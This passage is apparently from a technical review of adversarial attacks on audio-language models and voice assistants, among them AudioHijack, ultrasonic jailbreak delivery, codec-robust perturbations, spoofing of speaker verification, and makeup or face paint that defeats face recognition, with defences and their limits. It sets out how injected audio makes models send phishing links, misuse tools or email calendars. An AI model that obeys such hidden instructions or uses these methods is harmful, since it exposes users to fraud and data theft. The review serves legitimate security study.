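In one example, the model replied with a phishing message meant to lure the user to a fraudulent website. Another example exploited the conversation history. Before each new reply, a chatbot processes the earlier conversation, including its own replies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made the first reply include a statement that the model would follow an instruction to mention Italy. That statement became part of the input for the next reply, in which the model followed the instruction.

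The attack works even if the model has no internet access, because the user supplies the altered recording. But the user can read the promise in the model's first reply, and the researchers did not limit the strength of the perturbation. They showed with individual examples that the attack is possible, but did not report how often it succeeds.

### How AudioHijack works

AudioHijack, the attack by Chen, Wang and colleagues, also optimises the reply, but it has to work for requests the attacker has never seen and with changes that people are unlikely to notice. For an altered recording x′, the program minimises

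average over q of loss(model(q, x′), y) + α · distance(x′, x_r) + β · max(κ − A, 0).

The first term averages the loss over many user requests. This is expectation over transformation, with requests in place of rooms or camera angles.

The last term concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the sequence contributes to the next piece of the reply. A is the average share of attention that goes to the sound while the model writes y. The team noticed that in failed attacks most of the attention went to the user's request and too little went to the sound. The program therefore adds a penalty whenever A is below a floor, κ. With a floor of 0.3, for example, the penalty would be 0.2 for a share of 0.1 and zero for a share of 0.4.

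The middle term makes the changes resemble reverberation. The program cuts the recording into short pieces and convolves each with its own short filter, as a room would, instead of adding a perturbation. The filters start as a real room impulse response, which the program then adjusts. The penalty keeps the result close to x_r, the original recording with natural reverberation. The aim is for people to think the audio was recorded in an echoing room.

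Some models also round each short stretch of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Rounding gives no useful gradient because a small change in the sound usually leaves the entry the same. The program therefore replaces the single entry with a weighted mixture of entries when it calculates the gradient.

### Requests the attacker had not seen

The team attacked 13 open models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model they chose ten replies, such as "The audio is empty" or a message with a link. They used 100 user requests to compute a 15-second recording for each reply, then tested each recording with 100 new requests. The 13,000 trials therefore used only 130 different recordings.

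Average success rates, including those from separate tests of tool use, ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates of only 15% to 42%. It uses a list of about 1,000 sound entries, compared with more than 16,300 for the other models of this kind. The team suggests that the shorter list gives the attacker fewer ways to alter the input.

Three of the models could use tools. The table shows how often they carried out the attacker's action when the injected reply was an ordinary sentence.

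| Model | Search the web | Download a file | Read the calendar and email it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox-v5 | 100% | 86% | 95% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 91% | 78% | 83% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 91% | 89% | 59% |

The calendar attack had the lowest average, 79%. Voxtral-Mini did worst on it because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

On Voxtral-Mini, recordings optimised for many requests succeeded with more than 77% of new requests, while those optimised for a single request succeeded with 18% to 65%, depending on the misbehaviour. The attention penalty raised success rates by up to 14 percentage points for recordings optimised for many requests and by up to 33 points for those optimised for one. Optimising for only 20 requests gave success rates above 64%.

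An attacker may also need to alter only part of a long recording. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, a 15-second altered segment worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. With a 30-second segment, the rate for the ten-minute recording rose to 89%. However, these attacks only tried to make the model claim that it couldn't process the audio, and more complicated goals may require altering a larger share of the recording.

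### Microsoft and Mistral services

Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial services, one from Microsoft and two from the French company Mistral. They had computed the recordings on openly available versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, so the attacks on the services running those two models were close to white-box. The third service ran Voxtral Small, which was a harder test because its language model is different from Voxtral Mini's and much larger, although both process sound in the same way.

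| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot process the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Sends a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Success with phishing links fell to 14% on Voxtral Small. The team concludes that it is hard to make a different model reproduce an exact link, whereas a refusal can take many forms. The researchers acknowledge that their attack does not transfer well between model families, so it would probably succeed even less often against a model from another family.

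The recordings in this test had all worked on the team's own copies, so newly computed recordings would probably succeed less often. The team also defined the tools itself and reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces. The results show that the models would call those tools, but the team didn't test a phone or a finished assistant with its own permissions and warnings. The team reported the weaknesses to both companies.

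### How well AudioHijack hides its changes

Futurism's *The Quiet Place* describes the altered audio as "completely undetectable to the human ear", and CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* makes a similar claim in its title. The experiments don't support this, because they relied on signal measurements and included no human listeners. The method also adds reverberation that people may hear but are supposed to accept as natural.

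The table compares signal-to-noise ratios for AudioHijack and a conventional attack that adds a perturbation to the recording. Both attacks use penalties to limit the change to the recording.

| Carrier | Conventional attack | AudioHijack |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 22.15 dB | 29.27 dB |
| Other sounds | 25.30 dB | 28.61 dB |
| Music | 27.16 dB | 30.05 dB |

Music had the highest ratio. A ratio of 30 decibels means the carrier has about 1,000 times the power of the change made to it. But for AudioHijack, the three types of carrier differed by less than 1.5 decibels, and the team used only five recordings of each type. Other sounds scored better than music on a second measure, which compares spectra.

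The attacks are also harder to compare because the AudioHijack team measured the difference from a reverberated copy of the original, so the ratio leaves out the added reverberation. This is reasonable if the user has never heard the original, but with a familiar song, people may notice the reverberation first.

The team supplied all the recordings as files. Echoes in a real room would add to the artificial echoes, and AudioHijack's optimisation does not include a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, mentions unpublished results on injecting audio into a live voice chat. Without details of those tests, readers can infer little about how well the attack would work in a room.

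### Playing the sound through the air

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) tested the path from a loudspeaker to a microphone in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. Their white-box attack on Qwen2-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a few seconds of computed noise, with no music or speech as a carrier. The target sentences were "Hey Qwen" and two commands, one to delete calendar events and one to send money. When the sounds were given to the model as files, they produced the exact target sentence every time.

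The team then played the noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone, and gave the recording to the model. To prepare the noise for playback, they had made random changes to it during optimisation.

| Random changes during optimisation | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

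Removing random frequency bands mattered most, probably because it kept the attack from depending on frequencies that the loudspeaker or microphone reproduced poorly. But each percentage comes from ten replies the model generated with different random seeds, not from ten separate playbacks. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report the distance or the room, so their 100% success rate is hard to compare with the low rates of earlier targeted attacks in real rooms.

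An attack also counted as a success if the model merely wrote the chosen sentence. Qwen2-Audio had no calendar or bank account to control, and the noise did not have to get past a wake-word detector. The team calls the noise stealthy because they limited its amplitude, but they report no listening test. When they told the model to ignore background noise, it still wrote "Hey Qwen" every time.

*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on whether people can hear the attack. The attack injects signals in the same way as the ultrasonic attacks on older assistants, but at frequencies between 17,000 and 22,000 hertz, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce. The team measured how loudspeakers and microphones distort such signals and corrected for the distortion in advance, so that the microphone would recover long spoken prompts accurately.

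In one experiment, a loudspeaker played jailbreak prompts one to four metres from a recording device. A transcription service converted the recovered speech to text, which was given to Grok-4, a commercial language model. The jailbreaks scored 0.78 at one metre and 0.76 at four, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means the model refused nothing. With background noise of 50 or 60 decibels, only 2% to 4% of the words in the transcripts were wrong.

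Thirty-two people sat about a metre from a loudspeaker and tried to tell recordings with the hidden signal from recordings without it. They were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time, depending on the background sound, where guessing would give 50%. The participants were aged 21 to 63, so the test doesn't cover children, who often hear higher frequencies than adults. Ling and colleagues argue that the same channel could carry other instructions. Their tests make it plausible that the words would reach a model, but no model in the tests used a tool.

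An attacker can also speak over the user. Adding a spoken instruction to a recording failed on PandaGPT in 2023, but many newer models can follow speech. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed the user's speech with a second instruction that was ultrasonic, distorted, or audible but hard to follow, for example because it was in a foreign language. Some instructions began with phrases that resembled a system message. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters.

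Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's instruction 69.1% of the time on average. The test environment recorded which tools the model tried to use, and Liu and colleagues caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions. They also report that selected attacks worked in tests with volunteers on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. Like the music attack by Xu, Wei and colleagues, which reached Gemini over the air, this work suggests that attackers don't need an open copy of the target model.

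### Surviving compression

Phone calls, voice messages and uploaded songs usually pass through a codec, software that compresses sound. This compression can damage a perturbation, as MP3 compression can. Sadasivan and colleagues found that EnCodec, a neural-network codec, stopped their attack on the phone recordings at every compression level they tried.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for this situation. EnCodec first converts a recording into a compact set of numbers, from which it can reconstruct the sound. The attack program alters those numbers instead of the sound wave, so the reconstructed recording contains mainly the kinds of change that a codec preserves. While optimising the changes, the program also compresses the recording at randomly chosen quality levels with Opus, a codec common in calls and messaging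 apps.

The team compared this with an attack that altered the sound wave directly but used the same training with Opus and a perturbation of the same strength. The target was Qwen2-Audio, acting as a bank's voice agent, and the carriers were 50 recordings of ordinary banking requests. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen sentence with the codec set to 64 kilobits per second.

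| Codec | Altering the codec's numbers | Altering the sound wave |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80% | 24% |
| MP3 | 74% | 22% |
| AAC | 2% | 0% |

The attack also worked on MP3 audio, although the program never used MP3 during the optimisation, so the method is not specific to Opus. With Opus at moderate quality, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, averaged over three models and several tasks. Roh and colleagues attribute its advantage over the conventional attack to frequency, because about 88% of the perturbation's energy lay below 4,000 hertz, where codecs keep the most detail, compared with 70% for the conventional attack.

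AAC compression, which many streaming services use, stopped nearly all the attacks on the bank agent. It was less effective when the attack was hidden in music. In a test with another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, up to 84% of attacks on a copyright checker still worked after compression. A service therefore can't assume that compression that removes perturbations from speech will also remove them from music.

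These perturbations are strong, with about a quarter of the carrier's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 decibels). This may matter less in the situations that the team studied, where the attacker calls a bank, takes an automated job interview or uploads a song. In a call to an automated agent, there may be no human listening. The same recording would be much harder to use against a user who hears it.

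An attacker also has to compute the attack separately for each model, with full access to its parameters. It worked reliably for target sentences of up to eight words but mostly failed at 32. The team tested only digital delivery, so there is no evidence that the perturbation would survive both compression and playback in a room.

### Defences against AudioHijack

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested several ways to stop or detect their own attack. Most were adapted from defences for text models or speech recognisers.

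| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model and show it an example of an attack | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most types of misbehaviour |
| Ask the model to check its reply against the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms for 4% of harmless recordings |
| Hide part of the sound and see how much the output changes | 21% to 36% errors when set to give equal rates of misses and false alarms |
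| Distort the sound and see how much the output changes | Only slightly better than chance |
| Examine how the model divides its attention | Precision 0.98, recall 0.93 |

The model's review of its own replies worked best for obviously malicious output. It almost never detected unjustified refusals or false claims that the audio was empty, because these look like normal answers to the request. Distorting the sound helps detect some attacks on speech recognisers, but the reverberation-like changes probably survive the distortion.

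The attention-based detector compares how much attention the model gives to the sound and to the user's request. AudioHijack is designed to shift attention towards the sound, which leaves a recognisable pattern. The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the company that runs the model would have to install it.

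The team then simulated an attacker who knows about the detector and shifts the model's attention less strongly. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed many more attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in everyday use than these figures suggest, because precision depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless recordings, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the harmless recordings. Among 100,000 recordings with 100 attacks, it would catch 93 attacks and raise about 1,900 false alarms. Against the attacker who knows about the detector, it would catch 69 attacks and raise about 7,700 false alarms.

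## Checking who gave a spoken command

A speech recogniser identifies the words someone said but doesn't check whether that person is allowed to give the command. Without a separate check, a device will carry out a stranger's plainly spoken command as readily as its owner's, so an attacker needs to hide the command only if someone nearby might hear it and step in.

### The Burger King advertisement

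On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home devices near a television detected the wake phrase and read out the first line of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. Everyone in the room could hear the command, and the devices transcribed it correctly. The advertisement worked because the devices accepted requests from anyone within range.

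Burger King could trigger the device but did not fully control the answer either. The company had recently replaced the article's text with advertising copy, according to Fortune (2017), and other people then edited it to list ingredients such as "rat and toenail clippings".

About three hours after the advertisement's release, Google Home devices still lit up when it played but no longer answered, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017). The devices still answered a person who asked about the Whopper, so Google had probably blocked that recording. The same evening, Burger King broadcast versions with slightly different audio, which the company said triggered the devices again.

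Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told Roberts (2017, *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*) that the group had already warned the US Federal Trade Commission that people other than the owner could activate such devices. The agency had declined to investigate. Roberts concluded that the law did not appear to stop other companies from trying the same thing.

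Eight days after the advertisement, Google Home became able to tell up to six voices apart. In *Tomato, tomahto. Google Home now supports multiple users*, Google's Jeff Hamel (2017) presented this as a convenience, since each person could now hear their own playlists and commute times. A device that tells family members apart does not have to refuse strangers, and it can treat an unknown voice as a guest and still answer a question about hamburgers.

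### What each check stops

| Check | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | Most ordinary conversation | Anyone who says or plays the phrase | Saying it before a request |
| Speaker verification | Most other voices | A recording or imitation of the owner | Enrolling a voice, occasional rejections |
| Liveness of the voice | Broadcasts and recordings | A person speaking in the room | False rejections, sometimes an extra phrase to say |
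| Unlocked device | Commands to an unattended, locked phone | Commands while the phone is in use | Picking up the phone |
| Spoken confirmation | Accidental requests | An attacker who also plays a "yes" | A longer exchange |
| On-screen confirmation | Attackers who can only send sound | Someone holding the unlocked phone | No longer hands-free |
| Spoken PIN | Anyone who doesn't know the code | Anyone who has overheard it | Remembering it and saying it aloud |

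The wake word is public, so it shows only that somebody addressed the device. Some assistants now require it less often. BGR's *3 Cool New Features Your Google Home Just Received In May 2026* (2026) reports that in late April 2026 Google made Continued Conversation free, which saves users from repeating "Hey Google". Without the repeated wake word, the assistant has to infer from context which speech is meant for it. According to Google's June release notes (2026), Gemini for Home, then in early access, had become better at ignoring background speech. That should help it ignore a television drama, but an attacker can word a command exactly as a user would.

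Speaker verification would have stopped most but not all of the Burger King activations. If a voice check wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, the low chance of success would discourage someone attacking a single device, but an advertisement that reaches a million protected devices will still trigger about 10,000 of them.

A liveness check looks for signs that the sound came from a mouth rather than a loudspeaker. For example, small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies weakly, and a person speaking close to a microphone produces bursts of breath. These signs fade with distance, so they work better on a phone held to the face than on a smart speaker across the room. The device can also ask for a random phrase, which defeats a recording made in advance. A strict check could lock out people who speak through a speech synthesiser.

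Confirmation protects best when it uses a different channel from the command. An attacker who can play a spoken command can usually play a spoken confirmation a few seconds later, but cannot use sound to press a button on a screen. The screen also has to show what the user is approving, such as the recipient of a payment, or people will approve requests they never made.

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so three different random guesses have a 0.03% chance of including the right one. But people often choose obvious codes, which improves an attacker's odds. Saying the code aloud reveals it to guests and to any device that is recording. An attacker who has learned the code can hide it in a song like any other words.

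### What Alexa and Google's assistants require

The companies protect door locks more strictly than purchases or messages. According to Amazon's developer documentation, last changed on 30 September 2026, unlocking is off by default and the user has to enable it in the Alexa app. When the feature launched, Consumer Reports wrote that owners had to re-enter their account password, set a PIN and say it at every unlocking, and that three wrong attempts disabled the feature. Amazon's documentation describes no comparable restriction on locking a door, which an attacker has less reason to do.

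Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires either a PIN or a sufficiently high "authentication confidence level" to unlock a car through Alexa. The carmaker manages the PIN, which must have at least four digits. Creating a voice ID is one step towards the required confidence level. Speaker recognition can therefore partly replace the PIN, so an error in the voice check could help the wrong person unlock the car.

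Alexa owners choose how to protect voice purchases. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes an optional four-digit code, and its *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* explains how to disable voice purchases. Owners can also restrict orders to recognised voices, but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, this restriction does not cover Amazon Pay transactions or digital purchases such as Kindle books. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists sending and receiving one's own messages among the uses of a voice ID.

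Google says its equivalent, Voice Match, tells people apart and lets them start a conversation with "Hey Google". Other people can still use a shared device, and a guest who asks for music gets it from the account of the first person who set up Voice Match, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*. Owners can also turn on personal results without Voice Match. GearBrain quotes a Google warning that someone with a similar voice might be able to send an email, make a payment or see the user's calendar.

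The rules for locks depend on which Google assistant is running. The older Google Assistant asks for a PIN before it unlocks a door, as Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* describes. Gemini on a watch or phone refuses instead. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a specialist on Google's support forum wrote that Gemini does not support unlocking doors or garage doors, and suggested switching back to the older assistant. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that since the switch to Gemini, Google Home can neither lock nor unlock their doors by voice, because those actions need a PIN. Users therefore also lose the ability to lock their doors by voice, which is harmless.

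### Attacking the voice check itself

Speaker verification works much like face verification: the system accepts a recording x if its similarity to the user's enrolled voice, S(x), reaches a threshold θ. An attacker who wants a stranger's voice to pass can therefore look for a perturbation d that minimises

θ − S(x + d),

which falls to zero or below once the system accepts. Reversing the sign gives an attack that locks the owner out. A command hidden in a song has a harder task where the device checks both words and voice, because the same sound has to produce the right transcript and the right speaker.

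The voice check is easy to fool when an attacker can supply audio files and knows the model's parameters. *AS2T* tested a model that wrongly accepted about 1% of strangers and wrongly rejected about 1% of genuine users at its chosen threshold. After three small gradient steps on each stranger's recording, the model accepted all the recordings in the test as the enrolled person's voice.

*Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* describes a single sound that works with anything an enrolled person says. In a home where only the parents' voices can control certain appliances, such a sound could make the system mistake a child for a parent. The program computes one second of perturbation and repeats it to cover the whole utterance. If P(i) is the probability that the system assigns to speaker i, and t is the speaker to imitate, the program minimises

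max(highest P(i) among the other speakers − P(t), 0).

If the target has a probability of 0.2 and the leading speaker 0.5, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero when the two probabilities are equal.

The team computed a perturbation for each of 109 speakers and tested it on recordings of the other 108. To imitate playback, they simulated a room measuring 5 by 5 by 3 metres. They used 100 loudspeaker and microphone positions to optimise the perturbations and 20 others to test them. The strongest perturbation, with a peak about 11% as high as the voice's, succeeded 90.19% of the time on average. An equally strong perturbation optimised without simulated echoes succeeded 1.33% of the time.

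The attack was white-box, and the attacker had to know the layout of the room. The simulation also applied the same echoes to the voice and the perturbation, as if both came from one loudspeaker. A child and a hidden loudspeaker would be in different places, so their sounds would reach the microphone along different paths. The system also had to name one of the 109 speakers every time. A lock that can reject a voice as unknown is harder to fool, because the target's score has to exceed a threshold as well as the other speakers' scores.

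The simulated playback tests in *AS2T* have the same limitation and were also untargeted, but they are more informative about noise. The table shows the success rates when the background noise was as powerful as the adversarial recording.

| Background noise | No preparation for playback | Optimised with white noise | Optimised with room echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1.3% | 89.6% | 16.7% |
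| Individual sounds, such as car horns | 47.5% | 97.9% | 86.3% |
| Music | 59.6% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Babble of voices | 73.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

When the attack was not optimised for white noise, the system named the right speaker 98.7% of the time in that noise, which destroyed the perturbation but left the voice recognisable. Including white noise in the optimisation removed most of this protection, and the attack also worked better in the other kinds of noise.

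*AS2T* also tested whether attacks transfer among 14 speaker recognition models, again using audio files. For the most favourable pair of different models, 58.6% of untargeted attacks succeeded, but only 17.8% of targeted ones did. Success rates were far lower for most pairs.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack on audio-language models mixes a second instruction with the user's speech. A voice check that scores the recording as a whole might recognize the user's voice and approve both instructions. To prevent this, the check would have to identify who said which words.

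### Cloned voices

Voice cloning software uses a recording of a person's speech to generate any sentence in that person's voice. An attacker needs a recording of the owner, but does not need access to the verification model or knowledge of the room's echoes. Many people have posted recordings of their voices online. Cloned speech survives playback better than a finely tuned perturbation because it is ordinary speech.

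In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, published in February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox described using a clone of his own voice to pass the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account. The bank also asked for his date of birth, which many fraudsters could find. Cloning is the easier method for an attacker who can speak openly, whether on the phone or in an empty house. A perturbation has an advantage mainly when the owner is close enough to hear a strange command in their own voice.

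Detectors of synthetic speech rely on traces that cloning software leaves behind, and attackers can add a perturbation to hide those traces. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset for testing such detectors, contains speech from about 2,000 people and attacks made with 32 algorithms. It is the first in its series to include adversarial attacks alongside synthetic and converted voices.

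### Comparing transcripts before and after a distortion

The fragility of perturbations suggests a way to detect them. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) transcribe a recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a mild distortion g, such as removing some frequencies or rounding the samples to fewer levels. The system raises an alarm if

difference(transcript(x), transcript(g(x))) > threshold,

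where the difference is the number of characters to add, remove or replace, as a share of the length of the transcript.

Suppose the threshold is 20%. An ordinary request might change from "turn on the lights" to "turn on the light", which is one character in 18, or about 6%. A hidden command might change from "open the door" to "often the day", which is five in 13, or 38%. The recogniser needs no retraining, but it does twice the work. The transcript of ordinary speech in a noisy room can also change enough to cause a false alarm.

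The method detected four existing attacks reliably. An attacker who knows about the distortion can include it in the optimisation, however, by minimising

loss(x + d, l) + loss(g(x + d), l).

Both transcripts then contain the attacker's sentence l, so comparing them doesn't reveal the attack. If the defender picks a distortion at random, the attacker can average over the likely distortions, as with rooms. Hussain and colleagues found that such attacks defeated simple distortions more easily than distortions that reduce the sound to a compact description of what people hear and rebuild it from that description.

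Attacks made for playback may already have some of this resistance, since they have to work when played aloud in a room, and most of Wu and colleagues' music commands got past a defence of this kind. The comparison would also have accepted the Burger King advertisement and any clear cloned voice, because their transcripts stay the same for the same reason a genuine user's do.

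## Makeup and accessories that prevent a match

People who change their appearance to avoid face recognition usually want to walk past a camera without the software identifying them, whereas people who attack a voice assistant usually want it to do something. Product pages and news reports call any such result "defeating" face recognition, but it can happen in three ways. The software may not find a face in the picture. It may find the face but score its similarity to the person's record below the match threshold. Or the record may pass the threshold but rank below so many strangers' records that nobody looks at it.

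### Where recognition fails

IPVM, a company that tests surveillance equipment, tried four face recognition systems on people wearing medical masks. In *Masks Cause Major Facial Recognition Problems*, Kilpatrick (2020) reports that the systems usually failed to recognise the wearers and often did not detect a face at all. Only Avigilon's product recognised the wearers consistently, and only after the testers lowered the confidence it required for a match. An operator can recover a weak match this way, but changing the match threshold does not help if the detector has not found a face.

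A disguise that fails against a small watchlist can still work against a large database, where more strangers' records may rank above the right one. Suppose a disguised face scores 0.42 against the wearer's record, just above the match threshold of 0.40, and 1 in 20,000 strangers' records scores higher. On a stadium's watchlist of 1,000 people, the right record has about a 95% chance of ranking first. In a national database of a million, about 50 strangers will rank above it, so an investigator who checks only the first 20 results will miss it.

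### CV Dazzle and the detector it was made for

In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey presented CV Dazzle, a set of asymmetric makeup and hair designs meant to keep software from finding a face. According to *How to hide from facial recognition*, the original designs defeated the Viola-Jones detector, a 2001 method that was still common at the time.

Viola-Jones slides a window across the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. One typical test relies on the fact that the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks:

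D = average brightness of the cheeks − average brightness of the eyes.

If the cheeks average 140 and the eyes 80, D is 60, and the window passes a test that requires at least 30. Dark paint that lowers the cheeks' average to 95 reduces D to 15, and the window fails the test. The detector groups such tests into stages and rejects a window at the first stage it fails. This makes the detector fast, but it also means makeup only has to make the window fail one stage.

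Viola-Jones also learned from example photos, but only which rectangles to compare and how strictly. Newer detectors are neural networks that learn their own features from large collections of faces, including faces with hats, sunglasses and deep shadows. They combine evidence from the whole face, so a dark cheek lowers the network's confidence without ruling out a face. CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Makeup* (2026) says that modern detectors often detect painted faces for this reason. CaraComp has an interest in this claim because it sells face recognition software, but the explanation fits how the two kinds of detector work. Newer detectors are still vulnerable, because an attacker can optimise a pattern against a neural network too.

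### Disguises designed without a computer

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2025) asked six product designers how they would avoid recognition, without telling them how the technology works. The designers produced 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 on themselves, and 19 worked against every combination of camera and software they used. Most of the makeup failed, possibly because makeup tends to emphasise facial features, but one geometric design succeeded. The disguises that worked hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose.

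The team then filmed 39 people walking towards a camera at face height, as at an entrance gate. They wore safety goggles, hats and glasses with built-in lights, or snoods (tubes of thin patterned fabric pulled up over the face). The software named one person per video by majority vote over the frames. The table shows how often it named the right person, grouped by the study's own skin colour categories.

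| Disguise | White (22 people) | Brown (9) | Black (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% | 88% |
| Glasses with lights on | 59% | 89% | 62% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 56% | 50% |
| Goggles | 40% | 44% | 43% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 33% | 25% |

Petrelli and colleagues tried 54 software configurations and reported the best one for each disguise. A real system has to use one configuration for everybody, so it would probably do worse. In the smaller groups, one person changes the result by 11 to 13 percentage points, so small differences between the columns mean little.

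The team also counted the faces found in each video, to separate detection failures from recognition failures. For white participants without a disguise, the count was 391, 414 or 222, depending on how the software measured the distance between embeddings, although the videos, the detector and the recognition model were the same. Detection happens before embeddings are compared, so the count probably leaves out faces that matched nobody. It is therefore unclear how often the snoods hid the face from the detector and how often they only prevented a match.

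### From ordinary cosmetics to computed makeup

Everyday makeup can also make face recognition less accurate, as Dantcheva, Chen and Ross found in 2012. They collected pictures of women from YouTube makeup tutorials and made a second set by digitally adding lipstick, eye makeup or both to photos. This makeup was not designed to avoid recognition, however. Later collections often contained heavy makeup or were used to study impersonation.

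Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, designed makeup for dodging and tested it on real faces. They wanted it to look ordinary because a security officer may notice a strange pattern. Makeup can also stay on at a checkpoint, where travellers often have to remove hats and glasses. The attack was black-box, with FaceNet as the surrogate and ArcFace as the target.

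The program first finds out which parts of a face matter most to the surrogate. Let a be the photo to alter, p another photo of the same person, n a photo of a stranger who is not on the watchlist, and f(a) the face embedding of a. The program calculates

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.8).

L falls as the face gets farther from the owner's other photo and closer to the stranger. If the face's squared distance is 1.5 to the stranger and 0.4 to the owner's other photo, L is 1.9. If makeup changes these distances to 1.3 and 0.9, L drops to 1.2. The program displays the gradient of L as a heatmap over the face.

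The researchers then added makeup to the most important region with a virtual makeup app. They kept to common techniques, such as eye shadow, blush, lipstick, contouring and reshaped eyebrows, and to everyday colours. After each addition, they calculated a new heatmap and added more makeup, as long as the surrogate still recognised the person:

1 − cosine similarity(altered photo, person's other photos) < threshold.

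The researchers stopped adding makeup as soon as recognition failed, to keep it light. They used a computer to decide where the makeup went, but not to compute a detailed pattern like the one on the eyeglass frames by Sharif and colleagues. This probably made the design easier to copy by hand.

Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 took part in the test. A makeup artist copied each adversarial design onto the person's face. Each participant also wore random makeup for comparison, which was about as strong as the adversarial makeup or slightly stronger. In the digital photos, ArcFace recognised everyone with random makeup and nobody with adversarial makeup.

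Each participant then walked along a corridor three times, past two cameras with different angles and lighting. The researchers measured

recognition rate = frames with the right match / frames with a detected face.

Frames in which the detector found no face don't count, so the rate measures only match failure.

| Makeup | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61% | 52.53% | 47.57% |
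| Random | 31.69% | 35.78% | 33.73% |
| Adversarial | 0.90% | 1.53% | 1.22% |

The system failed to recognise participants in 98.78% of frames with adversarial makeup and in 52.43% of frames with no makeup. Random makeup lowered the recognition rate by about 14 percentage points, and the adversarial design lowered it by a further 32.5 points. Results also varied between people. Without makeup, the system recognised one participant in 21% of frames and another in 74%.

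A low match rate per frame doesn't prevent an alert if the person stays in view long enough. To avoid false alarms, the system raised an alert only after seven frames with a match, and the cameras recorded ten frames a second. If the seven frames need not be consecutive, a person without makeup would trigger an alert after about 15 frames on average, or 1.5 seconds. With random makeup it would take about 2 seconds, and with adversarial makeup nearly a minute. Adversarial makeup would therefore protect someone walking through a corridor much better than someone waiting in a queue.

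The test by Guetta and colleagues is strong evidence that makeup designed using one model can prevent a match by another, but it covered only one target model, one corridor and a narrow age range, and it needed a professional makeup artist. They restricted the colours and techniques to keep the makeup looking natural, and measured how colourful it was, but did not report asking observers whether anyone looked suspicious.

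### One pattern for every face

Guetta and colleagues' method requires a new design for each person. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that anyone could paint on their face in a few minutes. They used bold stripes or chevrons rather than trying to make the makeup look natural.

The program controls only the width, angle and colours of the pattern P. It blends the pattern into many people's photos,

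x′ = 0.6 · x + 0.4 · P,

and adjusts it to reduce the average cosine similarity between the painted faces and other photos of the same people. A pattern with so few settings can't exploit fine details of a model, but it is easy to paint and tolerates small errors. For most models, slight changes to the width, angle and colours altered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The team optimised patterns on four recognition models and tested them on ten. They first had GPT-5.2 redraw 92 photos with the pattern on the face, a method that follows the shape of a face better than simple blending. They then took 1,120 photos of 20 volunteers, with and without face paint, in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how often some of the models recognised people wearing the best pattern, a chevron design.

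| Model | Generated images | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 3.5% | 55.3% |
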